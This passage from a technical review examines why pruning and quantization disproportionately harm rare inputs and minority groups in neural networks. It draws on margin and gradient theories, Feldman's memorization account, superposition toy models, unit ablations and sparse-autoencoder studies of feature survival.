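*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* offers some theoretical support. In its simplified model, a limited set of "lucky" neurons learns each minority feature, and magnitude pruning can remove them. But the pruning there is temporary. It silences the neurons while the network processes an input, and training then strengthens the same neurons to compensate. This would explain how pruning during training could narrow the gap between common and rare classes, even if pruning a finished network widens it.

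### Rounding and narrow margins

Round-to-nearest quantization rounds weights instead of selecting some to delete. The rounding error is at most half a step, whether a weight matters for one input in ten or one in a thousand. The harm should therefore depend on how large a disturbance it takes to change each answer. According to Wang and Bagci, a correct answer stays correct as long as its margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer is larger than the disturbance.

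Rare inputs can easily have narrow margins. In the weight-decay example, suppose that the weight is also the score of the right answer and that the best wrong answer scores zero. The margins are then 0.99 for the common group and 0.5 for the rare one. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it makes 0.05% of the common group's answers wrong and 4.8% of the rare group's. The rare group's error rate rises about 100 times as much, even though rounding adds the same level of noise to both groups.

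The margin account works well for whole tasks. Across Wang and Bagci's models, a task's average margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in how soon tasks failed, and in six of seven models it was a better predictor than the task's original accuracy. The account works badly for individual facts. The margin's rank correlation with a fact's survival under compression was only 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for the frequency of the answer, so narrow margins alone don't explain why rare facts fail first. Perhaps the same damage disturbs some facts much more than others, in which case survival would depend on the size of the disturbance as well as the margin.

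Unlike plain rounding, GPTQ favours common inputs, because it corrects errors only on its calibration data. This is probably why GPTQ with English calibration data harmed performance in Hausa much more than plain rounding did in Chimoto and colleagues' tests. But even with plain rounding, performance fell three times as much in Hausa as in English, so something else must also be involved.

### Groups that share the same weights

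The saliency argument concerns weights that only one group needs. Tran and colleagues developed a theory that also covers weights that several groups share. They start from a limit on a group's excessive loss R, the rise in its average loss after pruning:

R ≤ ‖g‖·d + ½·c·d² + a remainder of order d³

Here d is the distance that pruning moves the weights, or the square root of the sum of the squared deleted weights. The gradient g is the vector of slopes of the group's own loss, one for each weight, and ‖g‖ is its Euclidean length. The greatest curvature of the group's loss in any direction is c.

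The gradient term gives small groups more to lose. Training ends when the gradient of the overall loss is zero, but the groups' own gradients don't have to be zero as long as they cancel out. With two groups, a and b, of sizes n_a and n_b:

n_a·g_a + n_b·g_b = 0, so ‖g_b‖ = (n_a / n_b)·‖g_a‖

If group a has 900 examples and group b has 100, the gradient of group b's average loss is nine times as long as group a's. A small change in the weights that lowers group a's average loss by 0.01 raises group b's by 0.09.

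The curvature term depends more on uncertainty. For a classifier with two classes, Tran and colleagues prove a limit on the curvature that includes the average of f·(1 − f), where f is the probability the network assigns to one of the classes. The product is 0.25 when f is 0.5 and about 0.01 when f is 0.99. A large group can therefore have high curvature if many of its members are close to the decision boundary.

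In the UTKFace experiments, smaller ethnic groups tended to have larger gradient norms. "Others", the smallest group, had a larger gradient norm than the White group before pruning and lost far more accuracy after it. But these measurements come from one face dataset, and the theory behind them has several gaps.

An upper limit shows only how much a group could lose. The gradient term assumes that pruning moves the weights in the worst possible direction for the group. When there are two groups and the network is at a minimum of the overall training loss, their gradients point in opposite directions, so any small change that harms one group through this term helps the other. Pruning could just as well help the smaller group, and the formula doesn't determine which will happen.

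The result about group size also holds only for two groups. With three groups that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, the smallest can have a gradient of zero if the contributions of the other two to the overall gradient cancel out. The proof therefore doesn't cover UTKFace's five ethnic groups, even though their gradients followed the expected pattern.

The gradients also vanish if the network fits all of its training data, because each example's gradient is then close to zero. That leaves nothing to cancel, and the limit on curvature shrinks as well. This is a serious problem for the theory because it happens often. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that deep networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, even when they do much worse on new ones.

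### Memorizing the long tail

Feldman's own theory begins with this close fit, which had puzzled researchers because it includes outliers and wrong labels. A network can only fit such examples by memorizing them. Feldman measures how far training has memorized an example like this:

memorization = P(correct, if the example is in the training set) − P(correct, if it is left out)

If networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly 95% of the time and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the photograph's memorization score is 0.85.

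Feldman explains why memorizing odd examples could be useful by treating each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare. The bird class, for example, includes many species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Some subpopulations will have only one example in the training set. That example may be an outlier that will hardly ever recur, or it may represent a kind of bird that will turn up regularly in new photographs. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize the example in both.

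Feldman calculates how much the error rate rises when an algorithm doesn't fit examples that are the only one of their kind. The calculation assumes that subpopulations follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common, for example, is a tenth as frequent as the most common. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. In a task with ten classes, an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm.

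Compression comes in as a limit on memorization. Feldman gives the added error for an algorithm whose memorization scores can't exceed 0.5, again with ten classes:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error (%) | Added error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3 | 3.5 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7 | 3.1 |

The same limit hurts a group more than twice as much if the group has a fifth as many examples, or if it has the same number of examples but five times as many subpopulations. The theory therefore predicts that a large group can also suffer if its members vary a lot.

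But Feldman assumes, rather than shows, that pruning limits memorization. His admittedly simplified argument is that memorizing an odd example takes extra capacity. The moderately pruned networks that Jin and colleagues retrained can't have been short of capacity, since they usually fitted their training images as well as intact networks did. Heavy pruning matches the assumption better, since it did worsen the fit in some of their networks.

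### Which training images matter

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on uncompressed networks. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. This let them measure memorization by comparing networks trained on a given image with those trained without it, rather than retraining networks with each image removed in turn.

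About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, although they included outliers and mislabelled images as well as atypical ones.

Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs of images in CIFAR-100 in which a memorized training image strongly affected accuracy on a test image of the same class. These pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and most of the 888 depended strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, cut accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, and nearly all of that loss came from those 888 images.

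This is good evidence that networks store information that helps with only a few inputs. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which makes memorization look more useful than it would be for new photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and their images usually looked similar without coming from the same series.

Feldman and Zhang expected compression to disproportionately harm underrepresented groups, but they didn't compress any networks. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks rather than images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the results as support but cautions that the theoretical settings may not carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that networks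 can combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases. If so, forgetting a rare example could hurt performance on more inputs than the few that resemble it.

### Removing what the average input doesn't need

A more direct test is to remove the parts of a network that least affect the average loss and see which abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* with OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. They worked with directions, which are patterns of change across many weights, rather than single weights. They used about 20 million tokens of text to estimate the average curvature of the loss along each direction. In two weight matrices in each of three layers, they kept the directions with the highest curvature, which together made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

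Memorization can be found in the directions where the loss is flattest on average, even though earlier studies found that the loss is sharply curved around memorized examples. Each memorized passage has its own sharp directions, which look flat when curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose that a direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one input in 100,000 and zero for all others. Its average curvature is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every input has an average of 1, so it looks 100 times as important.

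The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit also did some general harm, since perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. But the harm varied a lot between tasks. The model could still use a fact it had just read, while its recall of facts from training got clearly worse.

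Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. This agrees with the frequency argument, though the ranking of relations is rough, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model trained on different data and it doesn't measure frequency exactly. Chief executives are also hard to guess, which may partly explain the large drop.

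Arithmetic fits the frequency argument less well, because simple sums aren't rare. In one problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has either memorized many sums or uses specialized directions for precise calculation. They caution that a low-curvature direction may hold a sophisticated mechanism, not just a memory. A common skill can apparently still depend on parts of the network that most text doesn't use.

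The same method improved an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit reduced the share of those images that the classifier gave the false label from 82% to 3.5%. It then gave the true label to 66.5% of them, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing low-curvature directions can therefore help or harm, depending on whether what the network memorized was true.

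It's less certain that curvature is the best way to find memorized material. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest components of the weight matrices without using any data, suppressed recitation about equally well at a similar perplexity. Merullo and colleagues think the two edits may remove largely the same components, but didn't check directly. Neither edit is a standard compression method, so ordinary pruning or quantization might not produce the same ranking of tasks.

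### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about which inputs will suffer and when.

| Proposed cause | Inputs that should lose most | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost to the average loss | Those that need weights that common inputs don't use | Calibration data with more rare inputs should reduce the damage |
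| Few spare copies of a feature | Those with little redundancy | Random pruning should also hurt rare inputs more |
| Narrow margins | Uncertain answers, whether common or rare | Common and rare inputs with equal margins should lose equally under plain rounding |
| Opposing gradients | Groups that the network has not fitted well | The gap should shrink when the network fits all its training data |
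| Lost memorization | Those that depend on one or two training examples | The network should forget wrong labels along with useful rare examples |

Wang and Bagci found that facts with rare answers were less likely to survive under all seven kinds of damage, four of which were random. This is hard to explain if compression hurts rare examples only because losing them barely changes average performance, since damage that doesn't depend on the data should not affect rare inputs more. Redundancy could account for the result. Narrow margins could too, but the effect of frequency remained when they held each fact's margin constant.

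The explanations based on average loss and opposing gradients both depend on a group's share of the data, not just its number of examples. Suppose someone adds 10,000 photographs of young people to a portrait collection without adding any of older people. Deleting weights needed only for older people would then raise the average loss by less, and the gradient for older people should become larger relative to the gradient for young people. Under the memorization theory, the extra photographs should make little difference for older people, because the network still has the same examples of them to learn from.

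The memorization theory could also be tested on individual images, since Feldman and Zhang published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Researchers could prune a network and check whether it loses more accuracy on test images that depend on a single training image than on other test images with the same margins. If it does, losing memorized examples causes damage that narrow margins don't explain. Narrow margins would be enough to explain the damage if both sets lose equally.

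## What does superposition imply about parts that seem unused?

A part of a network that can be removed without changing the results of a test may be unused only on the inputs in that test. According to the theory of superposition, a network can represent many rarely active features with far fewer neurons, so most neurons help represent several features. Removing one neuron could then damage several rare features at once while leaving almost every input unaffected. This happens in very small networks, and single neurons in image classifiers can matter a lot for a few classes. Researchers still disagree about how far superposition explains large language models, and about whether rare features would be lost first.

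### Features that share dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of fur or the fact that a text is in French. Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in the network's activations. The outputs of two neurons, for example, can be plotted as a point on a plane, and the further that point lies in a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if a network uses two neurons for five features, some of the directions overlap, and an active feature makes others look slightly active too. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, which causes this interference.

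Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the values of the features and h is the shorter list. Each feature has its own column of weights in W, which is its direction. To restore the features, the network applies the same weights in reverse (Wᵀ), adds a constant called a bias (b) to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero, a step called ReLU. Training reduces this loss, averaged over many inputs:

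loss = Σ Iᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which Elhage and colleagues set by hand. They also chose how often the features were active. (They call rarely active features sparse, which has nothing to do with the sparsity of a pruned network.)

In one experiment, a network had to fit 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, beginning with the less important ones.

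*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps explain why. Suppose that two features are each either 0 or 1, are active independently with probability p, and have to share one number. If the network stores only the first feature, it gets the second wrong whenever the second is active, so the average squared error is p. It could instead store the first feature minus the second. The number is then 1 if only the first is active and −1 if only the second is, and ReLU can separate these cases. The network makes errors only when both features are active, because they cancel out and it gets both wrong. The average squared error is then 2p². If p is 0.1%, the error is 0.001 when the network stores one feature and 0.000002 when it stores both.

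The more often a feature is active, the more room it gets. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions and five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs. The features' directions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was made more common, the other directions moved away from it, and they moved closer when it was made rarer. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

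Some rare features may therefore be missing before anyone compresses the network. Rarity isn't the only cause, since *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow networks drop some features even when all features are equally common.

### Deleting one dimension of the pentagon

Take five features, A to E, whose directions form a pentagon in that order. Each direction has length 1, and each feature is active independently on 0.1% of inputs. Turn the pentagon so that A points straight up, then delete the vertical dimension, as pruning a neuron would. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the bias and ReLU. If a feature's direction makes an angle θ with the horizontal, the deletion leaves this share of its signal:

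signal kept = cos²θ

The cosine is squared because the deletion shortens the direction twice, once when the network stores the feature and again when it reads it back.

| Feature | Angle with the horizontal | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90° | 0% |
| B and E | 18° | 90% |
| C and D | 54° | 35% |

The deletion also changes the interference between features. Before it, an active feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each of its neighbours. Afterwards, C adds 0.56 to the reading of B, while C's own reading is 0.35. When C is active alone, B therefore has the highest reading, and when D is active alone, E does. The bias and ReLU wouldn't prevent this. A bias of −0.31, just enough to cancel the original interference between neighbours, would leave readings of 0.25 for B and 0.04 for C.

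The deletion changes nothing on the roughly 99.5% of inputs (0.999⁵) that contain none of the five features. Rotating the pentagon would change how much each feature loses, but the five would always lose half of their combined signal.

Pruning could instead delete the two weights in A's column, which would erase A and leave the signals of the other four intact. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a column in this kind of network as "used" on an input only when its feature is active, because removing the other columns hardly affects the output. A's column is therefore unused on 99.9% of inputs, even though A depends on it completely.

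### Unused or only untested

A part that has no effect on any input is safe to delete. A part that had no effect in a test is safe only if the test covered every kind of input on which the part matters. Suppose that removing a part changes nothing on N randomly chosen inputs. The 95% upper limit on p, the share of inputs on which the part matters, comes from:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

With 10,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.03%, or 300,000 in a billion queries. The test can't rule out any rate below that, including zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million inputs.

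This calculation assumes that the test inputs are independent and resemble those the network will later receive. Calibration text provides less evidence than its number of tokens suggests, because tokens in the same passage mostly concern the same topic. If a topic appears in none of 128 random passages, the number used for Wanda, it could still appear in up to 2.3% of all passages.

Even a test that includes inputs with the affected features can miss the damage if it reports only overall accuracy, because only about 50 of 10,000 inputs would contain any of the pentagon's five features.

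### Removing one unit at a time

Zhou and colleagues showed how much an average can hide in a real image classifier. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), they trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place and tested it on 200 photographs of each. They then disabled one unit at a time by setting its weights to zero. (A unit here is a filter that looks for the same pattern all over the image.)

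Disabling a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. The overall drop amounts to about 146 extra mistakes on the 73,000 test photographs, and these two classes account for about half of them. Disabling a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

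In the last layer they tested, disabling any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates these losses somewhat, but chance can't easily explain why the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. Disabling the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while disabling randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

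These results are strong evidence that a part can barely affect average performance and still be important for particular inputs, but they are weaker evidence for superposition. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and this damaged single classes less than removing individual units did. Information about a class was therefore partly concentrated in particular units. Removing a unit used only for beds would also change average performance as little as removing one that represents several rare features.

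The results also don't show that rare classes lose the most accuracy. Bedrooms aren't rare, and every class had the same number of test photographs. The results do give some support to pruning by size. Units with larger weights tended to matter more both for overall accuracy and for the class they affected most, so removing the units with the smallest weights would tend to spare the specialized ones.

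### Neurons for rare tokens

In language models, some neurons have an unusually large effect on rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, studied the last layer of neurons in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average value, one neuron at a time, and measured how much the model's loss changed on about 25,000 tokens of web text. About 1% of the neurons stood out for their influence on rare tokens, while they found no such group for common tokens. The influential neurons tended to be active together, but they didn't form a separate module that would be easy to exclude from pruning.

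The study measured how much the loss changed but not whether it rose or fell, so a neuron with a high score may help or hinder the prediction of rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) describes some neurons that make rare tokens more likely and others that make them less likely. Liu, Wang and Li also left out the rarest tokens, for which the question matters most, because the results were inconsistent.

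Average loss can even make a useful neuron look harmful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that makes the model less certain. It slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. If a test contained mostly easy tokens, removing this neuron might lower the average loss.

Some neurons are clearly essential. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), silencing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion weights, made it answer basic questions, such as the capital of France, with garbled text. Such neurons are easy to find because removing them affects almost everything the model does. It is harder to tell whether a neuron matters when removing it barely changes the test results.

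### Superposition in large models

The toy networks prove that superposition can happen. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which examined Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, says only that they show it "definitely occurs in at least some situations". Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

The best direct measurement concerns the output layer of language models, which turns the model's activations into a score for each token. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined this layer in four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, and treated each token as a feature. Some overlap is unavoidable because more than 50,000 tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as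 it was in their toy network when nearly all features were represented. Shi and colleagues note that this analysis doesn't cover the intermediate layers, where a model would represent most of its information about the world.

For those layers, the main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers have used them to extract about twelve million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats such results as direct evidence of superposition, because the features far outnumber the model's dimensions.

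*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) disagrees and calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact. Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so a large dictionary doesn't prove that the model uses that many features. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well on several tests as fully trained ones. Some features also don't correspond to a single direction, and the toy networks may be a poor guide to those.

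Superposition was originally proposed to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can have other causes. Two features can have directions at right angles, so that they don't interfere, and still not line up with the neurons. If both directions lie at 45° to two neurons, each neuron responds to both features. Random noise during training can also spread features over several neurons, even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

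The dispute is less important for compression, because a neuron can look idle on most inputs and still serve several rare features, whether or not superposition is the reason they share it. In the 45° example, the network has no more features than dimensions, but deleting one neuron still halves the signal of both features.

### Spares, substitutes and noise

Some parts that seem unused really are unused, especially in a network with far more weights than its task requires. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found units that mattered for most classes, units that mattered only for particular classes and units that didn't matter for any class, though the last group may still have mattered for a few unusual images within a class.

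A part can also do work that other parts can take over. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, randomly silencing half of the units in one layer at each training step. Removing any single unit from that layer then did much less damage to individual classes. Removing units from the layer before it did more damage, which they interpret as compensation.

Testing parts one at a time can't distinguish a useless part from one that has a substitute. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys that information. Pruning usually removes many parts together, so a network can lose an ability even if each part looked unnecessary when tested alone. Testing parts in groups would reveal this, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

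A third possibility is that the part is noise created by superposition. When features overlap, the network ends up with connections between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these connections make the loss worse or at least don't improve it. In the pentagon, W and Wᵀ together produce 25 connections from features to readings. Five carry the features' own signals, and the other 20 are interference. Removing only the interference would be harmless, but pruning can't do that directly because all 25 connections come from the same ten stored weights.

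Olah and colleagues tried to separate real connections from interference in networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. One method was to remove each connection and count it as real if the average loss rose by more than 0.0001. That may work well when features are active on 2% of inputs, as in their experiment, but it could mistake a connection for interference if it matters only for much rarer features.

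Comparing networks may work better for rare features. When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts, the real connections were positive in both, but the interference differed. They describe their note as very preliminary, and it covers only toy networks. If the pattern holds in larger networks, a connection that appears in each separately trained network is probably useful, even if it is rarely used.

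### How many features can a network compute?

Superposition leaves much less room for pruning when a network has to compute new features than when it only stores old ones. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storing features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for the kinds of task they studied, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Doubling the neurons therefore raises this limit by somewhat less than a factor of four.

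Adler and Shavit's proof relies on counting. One of their tasks is to output a set of features in a new order. With 1,000 features, there are 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × 998 × …) possible orders. For one network design to handle any of them without error, each order needs its own setting of the weights. Telling that many settings apart takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. At 16 bits per weight, the network needs at least 534 weights, and at 4 bits it needs at least 2,133. Quantization and pruning both reduce the total number of bits, which can't fall below this minimum. Adler and Shavit prove a similar limit for networks that may make some errors.

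According to theoretical work on superposition, there is an explicit limit on how far a model can be compressed without reducing what it can compute. But the limit applies to a design that must be able to perform every task in a large family. A trained model performs only one particular set of tasks, which may need far fewer bits. The theory also doesn't establish how close existing models are to the limit, or which features a model would lose if compressed beyond it.

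### Which features should go first?

Superposition suggests two opposite predictions. The first is that rare features are more fragile because they get less space. In the toy network of Liu, Liu and Gore, the most common features had the longest vectors and overlapped little, while less common ones had shorter vectors and overlapped more. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar, earlier theoretical result, in which the best solution was for less important features to share space.

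It takes less disturbance, of any kind, to make a network misread a feature whose direction is short and crowded. In Wang and Bagci's tests, random damage removed facts with rare answers first. The low saliency of rarely used weights can't explain that result, but short, crowded directions could help explain it. Nobody has measured the directions of those facts, so this is still a conjecture.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proposes the opposite to explain why rare features outlasted common ones in its measurements. It suggests that common features depend on many heavily shared weights, so pruning is likely to hit some of them. Rare features would depend on fewer weights with less overlap, which pruning is less likely to disrupt all at once.

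Which prediction is right depends partly on whether a feature needs all of its weights. Suppose pruning removes half of the weights at random, and a rare feature uses two weights while a common one uses ten. If losing any weight destroys the feature, the rare one survives 25% of the time and the common one 0.1% of the time. If one remaining weight is enough, the rare one survives 75% of the time and the common one 99.9%, as with the common diseases that have spare detectors. Real features are probably somewhere in between, and pruning methods don't choose weights at random, so this calculation isn't enough to show which prediction is right.

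Researchers could also look at a pruned network's mistakes. If features share dimensions, pruning should cause the network to confuse particular pairs, as it confused C with B in the pentagon. Those pairs should overlap in the intact network even when their meanings are unrelated. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tended to overlap features that rarely occur together, so the confused features should often come from different contexts. If the deleted parts were only spare copies, pruning should cause no such confusions until the last copy is gone.

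Comparisons of rare and common features also have to account for signal strength. Rounding disturbs a weak signal proportionally more than a strong one, however often the feature is active. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, found that rarer features were no more fragile after controlling for signal strength. A fair test would therefore compare rare and common features that are equally strong when active, and check separately how much each overlaps with other features.

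## Do rare features disappear inside a compressed network?

Two studies from 2026 examined which features survive in compressed language models. Neither found that rarely active features disappear first, although one reading of superposition predicts this. In one study, rare features survived far better than common ones. That result is probably weaker than it looks, because the method may have counted features as surviving when they had only stayed close to a shared random starting point. Neither study covers features as rare as the words that small compressed models forget.

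### How a sparse autoencoder reads features

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of one or two thousand numbers or more. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from its dictionary of features:

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the original list, and z holds a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The TopK step keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) use this design in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* to control directly how many features are active. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to bring x′ as close to x as possible, on average, over a large sample of text.

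Because training reduces an average error, an autoencoder can neglect rare features just as pruning can. Suppose one dictionary entry could remove either an error of 1 on one token in 100,000 or an error of 0.01 on one token in 100. The second use reduces the average error ten times as much, so training will tend to refine a common feature before it adds a rare one. Gao and colleagues note that autoencoders need to be very large to recover all the relevant features. A feature missing from the dictionary may therefore still exist in the model.

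### Matching features before and after pruning

Borobia and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on intact and pruned versions of three models, each with 1 to 2 billion weights. They pruned the models to between 20% and 60% sparsity, either by magnitude or with Wanda. They compared the directions in the intact and pruned models' dictionaries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. A feature of the intact model counted as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

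They also divided the intact model's features into five equal groups by how often each was active. The table shows survival in the rarest and most common groups, along with the model's perplexity before and after pruning.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity | Rarest fifth surviving | Most common fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
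| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest of the five groups to the most common, a rank correlation of −1. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders give a perfect correlation in either direction, so the chance of getting one by luck is 1.7% in each condition. Luck can't explain 11 of them, but a flaw in the method could produce the same pattern every time.

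Many of the pruned models barely worked. Gemma 3 with half its weights removed by Wanda had a perplexity of 34,020, yet 65% of its rarest features supposedly survived. Wanda also raised this model's perplexity more than magnitude pruning did at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on larger models at 50%, so something may have gone wrong with the pruning. The intact Gemma 2 model's perplexity of 410 is suspiciously high too, which Borobia and colleagues attribute to testing it on short passages. The most trustworthy condition is Llama with 30% Wanda pruning, where perplexity rose only slightly. Rare features did better there as well, so broken models can't fully explain the result.

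### A shared starting point

As a control, Borobia and colleagues also trained several autoencoders on the same model, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. Only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched between seeds. For the intact Gemma 3 model, the figure was 2.7%. Strangely, about 19 times as many features (52%) matched between the intact model and a copy with 30% of its weights pruned by magnitude.

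Borobia and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning, but it could also come from how the dictionaries were initialized. They write that they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions, which suggests that the intact and pruned dictionaries started from the same random directions. Training changes a feature's direction mainly when the feature is active, so rare features may have stayed closer to their starting directions. They would then match across the two dictionaries whatever pruning did to the model. Borobia and colleagues did not report or test this explanation, which is an inference from their numbers and their description of the experiment.

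It wouldn't take much. Suppose that two copies of a feature start from the same direction, of length 1, and that training adds a change of length c to each. If the two changes are at right angles to the start and to each other, then:

cosine similarity = 1 / (1 + c²)

The similarity is 0.8 when c = 0.5, so the feature counts as surviving, but it falls to 0.5 when c = 1, and the feature counts as lost. If the two copies turn away from the start in unrelated directions, each can turn about 33° before their similarity drops below the threshold of 0.7. Two random directions in a model of this size would almost never have a similarity close to 0.7.

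Short training makes this more likely. Borobia and colleagues used activations from only 1.5 million tokens, repeated many times, and their dictionaries left 36–41% of the variation in the intact models' activations unexplained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs with one on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the large run's features after 5 million tokens, compared with 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already nearly as good at 5 million, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have settled. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that reconstruction error stops falling early, while the feature directions are still close to their random starting values.

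Whether features match between two sparse autoencoders may depend on whether both were trained with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection. They concluded that an earlier success in matching features between layers of the Gemma models probably depended on the shared seed. In autoencoders trained with different seeds on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, they found that only 30% of features matched.

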